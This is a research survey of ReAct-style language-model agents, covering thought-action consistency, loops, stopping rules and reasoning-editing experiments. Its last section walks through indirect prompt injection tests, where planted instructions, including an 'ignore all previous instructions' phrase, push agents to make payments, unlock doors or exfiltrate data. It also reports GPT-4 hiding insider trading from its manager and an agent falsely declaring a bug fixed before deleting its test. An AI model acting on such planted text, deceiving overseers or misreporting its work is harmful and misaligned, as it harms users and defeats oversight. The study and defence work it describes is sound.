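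Contradictions were equally common in RepairAgent's successful and failed runs and almost absent from the other two agents' runs, so the counts don't link contradictions to failure. Bouzenia and Pradel's advice that developers minimise them still seems sensible. While working on one bug, for example, RepairAgent, which uses GPT-3.5, wrote that all the tests had passed and in the next step that the bug was still there.

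Actions rarely departed from the thoughts before them. At least one such mismatch occurred in 12 of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs and in only 1 of its 10 successful ones, but the failed runs were also longer, with 40 steps on average against 22. If each step has a 0.8% chance of a mismatch, as in the successful runs, the share of runs with at least one is

$$1 - 0.992^{22} \approx 16\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.992^{40} \approx 27\%$$

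for the two lengths. Length alone could therefore explain a good part of the gap. A single mismatch can still be expensive. On the same bug, RepairAgent meant to refine a plausible fix but submitted an empty one, and the run went on until step 38, although the correct patch had been available at step 6.

Ignored results were also more common in failed runs, but AutoCodeRover ignored more than a fifth of its results even in successful runs. Ignoring a result doesn't always do harm, as was also the case for the scientific agents Ríos-García and colleagues studied.

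Changing direction can help. RepairAgent switched to an unrelated kind of action in 26.1% of pairs in successful runs and 16.7% in failed runs. In the failed runs, it often proposed one fix after another. OpenHands also switched more often in successful runs, but the difference was smaller. The three agents used different models and the bugs came from two collections, so the table can't show which agent's design is best.

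### Stuck runs under a ten-turn limit

Elder, Murthi and colleagues (2025), in *Live API-Bench*, gave ReAct agents questions about 11 databases and at most ten turns for each. The prompt used the "Thought", "Action" and "Action Input" format. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Mixtral 8x22B, with three different sets of tools. The ranges cover all four models:

| Tools | Completed | Average turns | Out of turns | Stuck |
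|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven general tools, such as filter and sort | 6–15% | 3.3–5.9 | 5–27% | 32–60% |
| About 49 narrower tools per question | 5–17% | 4.9–8.2 | 17–66% | 24–58% |
| One call answers the question, about 125 tools to choose from | 32–50% | 2.5–3.4 | 0% | 1–5% |

The "stuck" column probably overstates how often agents repeated steps without making progress. Elder and colleagues count a run as stuck if it failed and the agent called the same function at least twice in a row, even with different arguments. For example, to find Angela Sanders's major with the general tools, the correct solution filters the table by first name, then by last name, and then reads the answer. An agent that applied both filters correctly but failed because of a later mistake would count as stuck.

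Only failed runs can count as stuck, so the measure can't be used to test whether repetition is associated with failure. Getting stuck also overlaps with running out of turns. With the narrower tools, Llama completed 8% of runs, ran out of turns in 66% and got stuck in 58%, so at least 32% of runs were both stuck and out of turns.

On tasks where one call was enough, half or more of the runs failed, although no agent ran out of turns. Most of these failures were not "stuck" either. The agents stopped with turns left, presumably with a wrong answer in most cases, so a higher turn limit wouldn't have changed those runs.

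### Noticing that an action had no effect

Runs on the same task soon diverge, which makes it hard to compare how models react to the same problem. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by freezing runs just before a critical decision and giving each model the same history. OpenAI's o4-mini then judged each model's next thought and action.

One test used situations in which the agent's last action had changed nothing. In one example, an agent has to tell two employees about their invalid passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tries to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but the page still shows the chat with Mike. In the original run, the agent assumed that the switch had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike. Among models with complete results, the share of responses that made this kind of mistake ranged from 20.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 56.4% for two Llama models,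 with GPT-4o at 38.5%.

Retrying the action is a good response in that test, but not in another test where the history already contains three or six identical failed actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stop repeating the action in 22.7% of these cases, and Llama 3.1 70B in 59.1%. An agent that changed course without mentioning the repetition got partial credit, since it might have done so by chance.

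Another test measures how often models stop too early. The model must choose the next step after a coding agent's check shows that the bug remains. Claude 3.7 Sonnet treated the bug as fixed or otherwise ended its work in 18.5% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 40.4%. One agent wrote that none of the samples had a probability of zero any more, although the output still contained rows of zeros. It then deleted its test script and submitted.

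These percentages don't show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary runs, because the researchers looked for moments where agents tend to go wrong. The judge matched human labels on only about 76% of a 160-case sample, so small gaps between models mean little. The histories also came from other models' runs, and a model might notice another model's mistake more quickly than its own, or might continue the pattern it finds in the context.

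### Recognising useless results without stopping

An agent that keeps searching after a series of useless results may not have noticed that they are useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice useless results, separately from whether they decide to stop.

The agents answered HotpotQA questions in the ReAct format, with up to eight actions. In some runs, the scaffold replaced every search result with a paragraph from an unrelated question. In others, it replaced only the first one to three results, only results from the third onward, or none. An agent would therefore do badly if it always gave up quickly or never gave up.

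After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the result was useful or useless, so the agent itself never saw the question. When the source was failing, the models called its results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five such judgements in a row, Qwen3-8B answered on only 1 of 292 questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 on only 1 of 284. When the scaffold forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer at that point, it was right on 114.

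*From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) attributes similar problems in research agents to "inertia bias", a loss of objectivity about their own past actions. In the experiments with failing sources, the agents judged accurately but had trouble acting on their judgements.

An agent that stops at step six might be reacting to six useless results or just to the time. The researchers therefore compared runs at the same step:

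$$\Delta = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all results useless}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{latest useless, an earlier one useful})$$

Here "useful" and "useless" are the agent's own judgements. The contrast is positive if a long series of useless results leads the agent to stop, and zero if only time matters. It can be negative for a good reason, because an agent with some useful evidence may be ready to answer. The table gives the success rate in per cent, averaged over the six patterns of failure, with $\Delta$ in brackets:

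| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 19.2 (−0.11) | 26.3 (−0.02) | 44.8 (−0.06) | 50.9 (−0.07) |
| Stopping rule in the prompt | 20.6 (−0.31) | 26.7 (+0.09) | 43.9 (−0.18) | 52.6 (+0.08) |
| Action limit in the prompt | 32.8 (−0.18) | 31.2 (−0.10) | 46.4 (−0.20) | 58.1 (0.00) |
| Scaffold enforces the rule | 23.7 (+0.33) | 32.8 (+0.37) | 47.4 (+0.33) | 57.2 (+0.33) |
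| Action limit and enforced rule | 37.5 (+0.21) | 33.7 (+0.27) | 47.8 (+0.20) | 57.8 (+0.19) |

The rule was to answer after five useless results in a row. Written into the prompt, it hardly changed success, and only Llama and Qwen3-32B followed it even partly. When the scaffold enforced it by leaving "finish" as the only available action, success rose for all four models. (The positive $\Delta$ in those rows is no surprise, since the scaffold makes the decision.)

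The basic prompt didn't mention the limit or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing to search was not unreasonable. Adding this information, along with permission to answer from memory, helped about as much as the enforced rule, and helped Qwen2.5-7B much more. That model's main problem was answering too early, which the rule doesn't address.

Larger models did somewhat better. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help, but it still ran out of actions on 45% of the questions where the rule would have stopped it. Reasoning before each action helped only partly. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with a failing source, up from 11%. But when the source recovered after two failures, the model answered before getting a real result on 47% of questions.

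The researchers set the rule's threshold at five for sources that recover after at most three failures. If a source recovers more slowly, the scaffold can give up just before it does. The rule also needs a judgement after every result, which adds three to five model calls per question. For three of the four models in the table, a simple program that searched the agent's thoughts for keywords did almost as well, so the scaffold can use a thought even when the model doesn't act on it.

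### What a step limit hides

If a model would stop at step $T$ and the scaffold stops it at step $L$, the record contains only the smaller number,

$$\min(T, L)$$

When a run reaches its limit, we can't tell when the model would have stopped, or whether it ever would have. RepairAgent's limit is 40 steps and its failed runs averaged 40, so practically all of them must have reached the limit. These runs are evidence that the agent persisted, but not that it chose to give up at step 40.

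Researchers can change the action limit to test whether a model stops because of the evidence or because it has reached the deadline. Zhang, Wan and colleagues doubled their limit from 8 to 16 actions. With the limit stated in the prompt, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models typically answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth if a source was failing. They used about twice as many tool calls and were no more successful. With the enforced rule, they answered at the same point under both limits. Under the 8-action limit alone, either reason for stopping could have produced the same score.

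The program around the model can also cause a loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes how retries, tool calls or handovers between agents can continue indefinitely if no limit covers them. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a run that exceeds its maximum number of turns ends in an error, which distinguishes it from a run that produced a final answer. If a scaffold instead asks the model for one last answer at the limit, the two kinds of run are hard to tell apart unless the log records why each one ended.

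### Does the scratchpad encourage repetition?

A failed call stays in the scratchpad, and the model may copy it. This could cause the error loops that developers report. In 2022, Yao and colleagues saw agents repeat themselves and suspected that greedy decoding was the cause, but they didn't test the effect of the scratchpad.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured it directly in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. For a failed call $a$, its error message $o$ and the earlier context $c$, the measure is

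$$G = \log \pi(a \mid c) - \log \pi(a \mid c, a, o)$$

The record of a failed call made every model tested more likely to repeat that call, both with simulated tools and with real error messages from Python programs. When the models chose between four possible actions, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral one that only acknowledged the call. The text of the call accounted for 83% of the effect, and the error message made little difference. An instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. In the tile shop, the scratchpad might then record that a lookup failed because of an unknown field, without showing the call.

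In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) took 300 histories from runs of Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a set of tasks that need many tool calls, and removed the most recent call and its result from each. The model made that call again in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the record was left in.

The two experiments started from different calls. Gumaan made each failed call by altering a correct one, for example by dropping a required argument, so the models were unlikely to write it until they had seen it. Chen and colleagues removed from the record a call that Qwen3-8B had chosen itself. This put the model back in the situation that had led to the call, and it often made the same choice again. Gumaan also found this when the agents ran freely, as deleting the failed attempt and trying again multiplied exact repeats by 2.6.

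So a scaffold shouldn't simply delete old calls, and for small models, describing a failed call may work better than quoting it. It is an open question whether this also helps large models. In Gumaan's tests, the copying effect weakened as the models grew, but the largest had only 1.7 billion parameters.

Agents can repeat themselves even when they have the full history of a run. Chen and colleagues define a loop as a call that repeats any earlier call in the run and gets the same result. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with the full history, and in 57.3% when the scaffold summarised older steps to save space. Adding an explicit list of past actions to the summaries made little difference, with loops in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs.

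### Do loops cause failure?

Chen and colleagues compared six Qwen and Gemini models under summarisation. In all six, runs with a loop failed more often than runs without one, at an average of 59.5% against 33.4%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 48% and 12%. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) similarly reports a correlation of −0.69 between action loops and success. Again, both results could arise because hard tasks cause more loops and more failures.

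Chen and colleagues ran a better test by preventing the loops with a program that blocks repeated calls and returns the earlier result instead. Qwen3-8B's success rate was 25.3% with the program and 25.1% without it, and the model still generated repeated calls in about 70% of tasks.

They also trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the action that had eventually broken a loop over the action that had continued it. Loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1% of runs, and the average run shrank from 15 steps to fewer than 5, which by itself leaves fewer chances to loop. Success rose only to 25.9%, so the loops had mostly wasted steps on tasks the model would have failed anyway.

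The same kind of training raised Qwen3-14B's success rate from 45.1% to 52.3% and Qwen3-32B's from 37.7% to 44.8%. A plausible explanation is that larger models make better use of the steps they save, though the training may also have improved their choice of actions in other ways.

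## Experiments that edit or remove thoughts

In recorded runs, an agent's action usually matches the thought before it. Bouzenia and Pradel found mismatches in less than 5% of the thought-action pairs they labelled. The thought may have led to the action, or the model may have been going to take that action anyway and written a thought to match. Researchers can't tell which from recorded runs alone, but they can delete a thought, replace it or add a sentence to it, and then check whether the next action changes.

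Editing a language model's thought usually does change its action. The action follows the decision stated in the thought much more closely than the facts. In the order 417 run, the thought "The order has 260 tiles and a box holds 12, so I divide" contains a belief about the order, a reason for dividing and a decision to divide. Experiments can have very different results depending on which of these parts they edit.

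### A sum over possible thoughts

An agent could write many different thoughts at the same point in a run. To get the overall probability of an action, one has to add up the probabilities of reaching it through each of them. Stephens and Salawu (2025), in *Mathematical Framing for Different Agent Strategies*, do this for a whole run. With $s_{i-1}$ for everything in the prompt before step $i$, and each tool's result counted as part of the action, the probability of a sequence of actions is

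$$P(a_1,\dots,a_n \mid c) = \sum_{z_1,\dots,z_n}\ \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(z_i \mid s_{i-1})\,\pi(a_i \mid s_{i-1}, z_i)$$

(They write an integral, but thoughts are pieces of text, so a sum will do.)

Suppose the agent in the tile shop can begin by looking up order 417 or by going straight to the calculator. Without a thought, it chooses the lookup 40% of the time and the calculator 60% of the time. With thoughts, it writes one of two sentences first. All the numbers are invented:

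| Thought | Probability of the thought | Then lookup | Then calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I need the number of tiles." | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "This is a division problem." | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The probability of the lookup is now

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$$

so the lookup has become the likelier action. If the agent then uses the calculator correctly 95% of the time in either case, the chance of getting both steps right rises from 38% to 66%.

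Averaging over thoughts doesn't give the original 40%, because that is the probability of the lookup when the model has to write the action without a thought first. Stephens and Salawu call this inequality the key insight behind ReAct and conclude that thoughts make the right actions more likely, but the inequality alone doesn't imply that. If the agent wrote "This is a division problem" 80% of the time, the probability of the lookup would be 34%, lower than the 40% without a thought.

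When researchers insert a thought, they bypass $\pi(z \mid c)$ and isolate the thought's causal effect on the action. However, the inserted thought may be one the agent would almost never write.

### Deleting and swapping an agent's reasoning

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) introduces a task in which the right action depends on facts that keep changing. An agent has to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. Occasionally, a background job switches a file's lock and announces which file it switched, but not whether the file is now locked. The agent can always work out whether a file is locked from the history in its prompt.

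Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it had to write the command directly, and in about 2% when it reasoned first. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

To find out what in the reasoning helped, the researchers froze 400 histories for each model and put different text before the command. The table shows how many attempts broke the rule:

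| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| As many dots as the reasoning has tokens | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| An accurate table of locks and locations | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The agent's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

The results with dots rule out the idea that any extra text would do. The dots test this more directly than the placebo thoughts in Bhambri and colleagues' exemplars because they replace the thought just before the action. More surprisingly, the accurate table made the models attempt more than twice as many moves, and they often moved files that it listed as locked.

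Mouseli and Moayedi also made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. Given the locked history and the reasoning written for it, neither model moved the file. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, although the prompt still contained evidence of the lock. When the reasoning stayed the same and only the history changed, the choice to move the file changed in at most two pairs.

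The swap had a similar effect on Qwen3-8B when the file's lock had switched once since the start. It had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely moved the file in that test, whichever reasoning it was given.

In the same experiment, removing all earlier reasoning from the scratchpad made little difference to rule-breaking over eight turns, as long as the agent reasoned afresh at each one. Over sixteen turns, keeping the full reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's rule-breaking rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. But old notes can go out of date. In 75 cases, a note correctly said that a file was unlocked, and the job then locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 31 of these cases when the notes were in its prompt and in 10 when they were not. A tile shop agent could make the same mistake if it had written "260 tiles" and the customer then changed the order.

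Training also affects how often a model follows a bad thought. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) gave a model 400 choices between two actions in ALFWorld, and each time inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action. The model followed the argument in 81.75% of cases before training and 28.25% after. The trained model still benefited from its own reasoning, since its accuracy fell from 86.50% to 80.75% when it had to choose without any.

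### Adding one sentence

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze drawn in text. The agent has to collect a key, pass through a door and reach a goal. At every step it reads the whole map and typically writes about 1,500 tokens of reasoning before it moves.

The researchers cut off the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move at each one. The probability of the move it eventually made averaged 0.35 for cuts in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 for cuts in the last quarter. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through, roughly 520 tokens before the model stated a decision.

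A settled choice was still easy to overturn. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence which claimed, after a second look at the grid, that "the correct move here is" the model's second choice. They grouped the results by how strongly the model had favoured the move it eventually made:

| Probability of the eventual move before the edit | Share that switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
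| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A similar sentence that named no move changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases.

The model had to choose its move directly after the inserted sentence, so it had no chance to check the map and reject the suggestion. In an ordinary run it could keep writing and might recover, so the percentages are probably higher than the rate at which a stray sentence would change the final move.

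Replacing the reasoning had a large effect too. The researchers combined the map from one decision with the start of the reasoning from another, choosing pairs in which the agent had made different moves. The model gave the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move from the decision that supplied the map. This held even when they used only the first tenth of the reasoning. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its choice in only 5.8% of cases.

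Okcu and colleagues tried to get the same effect by editing the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A targeted edit produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random edit of the same size, even though the activations at that point contained information about how settled the choice was.

### How a parser can create a mismatch

If one added sentence can change an agent's action, agents should rarely state a decision and then do something else. Wang (2026) tested this in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* with agents playing Texas Hold'em poker. The agents wrote their reasoning, then a line labelled "DECISION", then the action in JSON.

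Wang first used a parser that searched the reasoning for phrases like "should raise" and treated the last match as the agent's decision. By this measure, Claude Haiku 4.5 acted against its decision 26.4% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 22.0%. When the parser used the labelled line instead, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. The first parser had frequently picked the wrong option because agents often mention several before deciding. DeepSeek-Reasoner's rate was 1.4%, though only 62% of its responses contained the label.

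This test compares two pieces of text without editing either, so it can't show that the decision line caused the action. It is also easy to pass, because the model only has to repeat a word it has just written. Still, anyone who checks a ReAct log for thoughts that contradict actions should first check how the parser or human reader interpreted the thought.

### From reasons to a decision

Wang found more trouble one step earlier, between the reasoning and the stated decision. In a second test, the agent had to write down its estimated chance of winning the hand, called equity, and its *pot odds*, which are the cost of staying in divided by what the pot will then hold. If the pot has 50 chips and staying in costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. The agent also had to restate a rule:

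- fold if equity is below the pot odds
- raise if equity exceeds the pot odds by more than 0.05
- otherwise call, which means paying to stay in without raising.

In one poker hand, Claude wrote that its equity was 0.42 and its pot odds were 0.167, then stated the correct rule, which requires a raise with these numbers. It then decided to call because the hand had only "marginal strength".

In 731 of the 1,928 decisions with complete answers, Claude chose a different action from the one the rule gives with computed odds. Wang could classify 653 of these: 37.8% came from a bad estimate of equity, 33.4% from a decision that didn't follow from Claude's own numbers and rule, and 28.8% were close calls. In 217 of the 218 cases where Claude misapplied the rule, it played more cautiously than the rule required, whereas random slips in comparing two numbers would have produced errors in both directions.

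Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically, without commenting on the quality of the hand, cut misapplications from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. DeepSeek-Reasoner made this kind of error much less often (8.4% of its classified errors), so Claude's caution isn't a general property of language models.

Claude's caution in departing from the rule may have been sensible in some of these hands. The rule ignores the opponents' likely hands and tells the agent to raise with any hand that clears the threshold, which few good players would do. The test still shows that the numbers and the rule in the text didn't fully determine the decision, so a reader who checked only those would have predicted the wrong action.

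### Correct beliefs and wrong moves

An agent can also have the right information and not use it. To estimate what their maze agent "believed" (a word they used only for what they could measure), Okcu and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that read facts such as the agent's position from the model's activations. They also asked the model questions about the same map, such as whether a move up would hit a wall.

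Across 33 maze positions associated with failures, the model correctly said whether a neighbouring cell was a wall 93.9% of the time. The researchers then looked at three decisions in which the agent had walked into a wall, and in all three the model correctly answered that the direction was blocked. They chose these cases because the agent had failed, so three out of three is not an estimate of how often this happens. The model also answered in a separate call, where it may have worked out something it hadn't when it chose the move.

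For a broader measure, the researchers defined the *belief-action gap* as the value an agent gives up by not taking the best move under its own decoded beliefs:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\,[g(s_{a'})] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\,[g(s_{a})]$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the probes assign to each possible state $s$, $s_a$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, and $g$ is an estimate of how much the agent values a state. In a constructed example from the paper, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47, when moving up would give 3.95, which is 1.48 more.

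Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap between the agent's moves and its decoded beliefs fell from 0.467 without reasoning to 0.268 with it. The probes' accuracy at reading the agent's exact position in new states also fell, from 34.8% to 13.1%. Reasoning therefore seems to have brought the moves closer to the decoded beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

The size of the fall is hard to interpret because the researchers inferred $g$ from the agent's own moves, separately for each condition. On new states, the model predicted 29.2% of the moves made without reasoning and 45.2% of those made with it, compared with 25% for random guessing. A value estimate that fits the moves better tends to show a smaller gap, even if nothing else has changed.

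Their data on changes of mind are easier to interpret. While reasoning, the model switched its preferred move 682 times in a sample of 46 decisions. Only 14 of these switches coincided with one of its answers about the map becoming correct or incorrect. In 66 of the 161 switches from a best move to a worse one, all six tracked answers stayed correct. The search agents in the stopping study behaved similarly when they called their results useless and kept searching.

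### When a thought replaces a tool call

An agent that reliably acts on its decisions will also act on a decision not to use a tool. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* tests a team of small agents coordinated by a Qwen3-8B model, with the coordinator's reasoning turned on and off. With reasoning on, the average number of tool calls per question fell from 2.7 to 1.1.

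This mostly improved results. On competition maths, the team stopped using tools entirely and its accuracy rose from 20.0% to 55.0%. On GAIA, accuracy rose from 12.7% to 23.0%. On one GAIA question about a line in a video, the model without reasoning called a nonexistent video tool fifteen times, until it ran out of turns. With reasoning, it noticed it had no such tool and found the line with a single web search.

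The same habit can cause errors. For example, the model skipped a calculation it needed, or searched for support for a mistaken guess. In the tile shop, a thought like "Orders of this kind usually have 240 tiles" could lead the agent to skip the lookup, and every later step would then be consistent with that thought.

These cases look different from Claude's poker hands, because the action fits the reasoning. The mistake is in the thought, where the agent treats a guess as good enough to act on, so a check for contradictions between thoughts and actions would not catch it.

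### A robot that barely responds to its reasoning

A link between thoughts and actions isn't automatic. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, studied DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. It reads camera images and an instruction, writes some reasoning and then outputs a short series of movements. The researchers replaced the reasoning in 100 simulated tasks:

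| Reasoning before the movement | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| The model's own, with the intended action reversed | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. With 100 tasks, the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 10 points, but there is no sign that correct reasoning helped more than gibberish.

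The text wasn't completely disconnected from the movement. Replacing or removing it changed about a fifth to a quarter of the gripper commands, though not in the direction that the new text called for. In a larger set of runs, when the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved accordingly in only 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and hardly moved in the rest. (Some of those cases may be harmless, since an arm that is still approaching an object has no reason to close its gripper yet.)

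The same paper reports a counterexample in Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. The model was about to continue through a left turn because it had reasoned about the green light for traffic going straight. When the researchers substituted reasoning about the yellow left-turn arrow, it slowed down. Automatically correcting its reasoning reduced the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7% in 300 difficult simulated drives. The two models differ in design, training and task, so the comparison doesn't show why Alpamayo responds to its reasoning and the other model doesn't.

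### Decisions, reasons and beliefs

Some of these findings seem to conflict. Inserting one sentence usually changed the maze agent's move, but Mouseli and Moayedi's edit to the file agent's finished reasoning changed its decision to move a file in just one pair. They edited only the statements about whether the file was locked, which did shift the model's answer when they asked it about the lock. The maze edit stated a new decision, whereas the file edit changed a belief and left the old plan in place, and the agent followed that plan.

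The file agent still needed its own reasoning to reach a safe decision, and neither dots nor a correct table could replace it. Reasons seem to matter most while the model is still working out what to do. Once the text contains a decision, changing a fact behind it may not change the decision unless the model reconsiders.

The same distinction explains how Wang's agents could carry out nearly all their decisions while Okcu and colleagues' agent walked into walls it could identify. Wang compared the action with a decision written just before it, whereas Okcu and colleagues compared it with the answer to a question the agent hadn't necessarily considered when it moved. The robot arm is the real exception, because even its stated intentions had little effect on its movements.

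Nearly all these experiments measured a choice among a few actions. A ReAct agent also copies values from its thoughts into tool inputs, so a false belief could directly change those inputs. If someone changed "260 tiles" to "240 tiles" in the thought before the calculator call, the agent might well still decide to divide but write `240 / 12`. The file and maze tests don't cover this case.

They also used fairly small models, which may depend more on written reasoning than the strongest models do. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Deleting such a model's thought may not change its action, because the model can do the same reasoning without writing it down.

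## Safety tests run inside the loop

Many safety tests check whether an agent calls a harmful tool. Suppose the tile shop's agent looks up order 417, and the result contains "260 tiles" and a stranger's instruction to refund €500 to some account. If the agent makes the refund, the attack has succeeded. If it tries to but writes the call in a form the parser can't read, no refund goes through, and the agent may be scored as safe.

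A safety score depends on the scaffold as well as the model. In a study of about 60,000 answers, mostly to multiple-choice questions, putting a model in a ReAct loop changed the average score by less than one percentage point. In a smaller study of harmful chemistry requests, however, one scaffold raised a model's rate of harmful answers by 70 percentage points.

### What the format can change

The parser's effect on safety scores is the best documented, because researchers have counted harmful actions both including and excluding the outputs it rejects.

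Thoughts also let testers read the model's stated reasons for its actions. In *InjecAgent*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) planted instructions in tool results and published some of the runs. In one, a user asked for the latest note containing the word "Budget", and the note held an instruction to pay $500. GPT-4 wrote that the note "contains instructions to initiate a payment", named the payment tool and called it. The thought suggests that the model treated the instruction in the note as a task from its user, although a model's written reason isn't always what caused the action.

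*Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes a simulation in which GPT-4 worked as a share trader and had a private space for reasoning. The agent received an insider tip, traded on it and hid the real reason from its manager. The researchers could compare its private reasoning with its report. They also ran the simulation without the private reasoning. This tests whether the agent behaves the same way when it can't write down its reasons first, but it leaves less evidence of what those reasons were.

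The format might also discourage an agent from refusing or asking a question, because the prompt repeatedly calls for an action. Some test prompts are more restrictive. The one in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) forbids follow-up questions to the user and requires at least two steps. None of the tests in this section compares the same harmful task with and without such rules, so they provide no direct evidence that the rules make agents less safe.

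### Instructions planted in tool results

Ruan and colleagues (2023) built ToolEmu, an early safety test in which a language model simulates the tools, so an agent can make a risky call without touching a real bank account. The failures it tests for include calls with made-up inputs, which can be dangerous if the invented value is an account number.

Zhan and colleagues based InjecAgent on ToolEmu's 330 tools and ReAct prompt. The prompt includes a rule against placeholder inputs such as `<id>` and an instruction to get the real value from another tool first. The rule suggests that placeholders were a familiar problem by 2023.

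InjecAgent tests *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read while working for someone else. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Each case starts partway through a run, when the scratchpad already holds a thought, a correct call to the user's tool and an observation containing the attacker's text, for example in place of a doctor's review. The agent then writes the next step.

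Thirty of the attacker instructions would do direct harm, such as unlocking the user's front door, and these attacks succeed if the agent's next action calls the harmful tool. The other 32 are meant to steal data, so the agent has to fetch the data, which GPT-4 makes up for the test, and then email it to the attacker.

### How malformed outputs make a weak model look safe

Suppose a weak model produces 100 outputs in a test like this. The parser can read 40 of them, and 20 of those 40 contain the harmful action. The attack success rate is 20% over all outputs and 50% over valid outputs. A stronger model produces 100 valid outputs, 30 of them harmful, so its rate is 30% either way. The weak model looks safer over all outputs, but only because the parser can't read most of its outputs and so no action follows from them.

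If $v$ is the share of outputs that are valid, the two rates are related by

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = v \times \text{ASR}_{\text{valid}}$$

where ASR stands for attack success rate. Zhan and colleagues report both. These are some of their results for agents with written actions, in per cent:

| Model | Valid outputs | Attack success, all outputs | Attack success, valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
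| Llama 2 13B | 1.7 | 0.9 | 50.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 24.1 | 21.1 | 87.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 45.1 | 39.2 | 86.9 |
| Claude 2 | 59.8 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.6 | 18.1 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4 | 98.8 | 23.3 | 23.6 |

Counting invalid outputs can make a model look safer. Qwen 7B carried out nearly nine in ten attacks when its output was valid, but its rate over all outputs was slightly lower than GPT-4's. Llama 2 13B carried out almost no attacks over all outputs, though only about 18 of its 1,054 outputs were valid.

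Counting only valid outputs has its own problem, because the model may fail in a different way on the cases that drop out. Llama 2 13B produced valid output every time when the tool results were harmless, so the attacker's text must have had something to do with the later failures. Some of the invalid outputs could be refusals that ignored the format. (The researchers also treated an output as invalid if it repeated the user's tool call or had no real content, so the category is wider than malformed actions.)

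In the example with 100 outputs, repairing the parser could give a rate anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on how many of the 60 unreadable outputs were harmful. A scaffold that lets the model retry after a format error would also give it more chances to write a harmful action that works. A single rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how many outputs were valid.

### The same model with written and native calls

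Zhan and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4 with native tool calls. Attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time with native calls and 23.6% with written actions. When the attacker's text began with "IMPORTANT!!!" and an order to ignore all previous instructions, the rate with written actions about doubled, to 47.0%, while the rate with native calls rose only to 7.1%. Nearly all of GPT-4's outputs were valid in both formats, so malformed actions can't explain the gap.

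A possible reason is that native formats give tool results a separate role, whereas the ReAct text format puts everything in one prompt, but the experiment doesn't test this. The comparison for GPT-3.5 is weaker because it used a different version of the model for each format.

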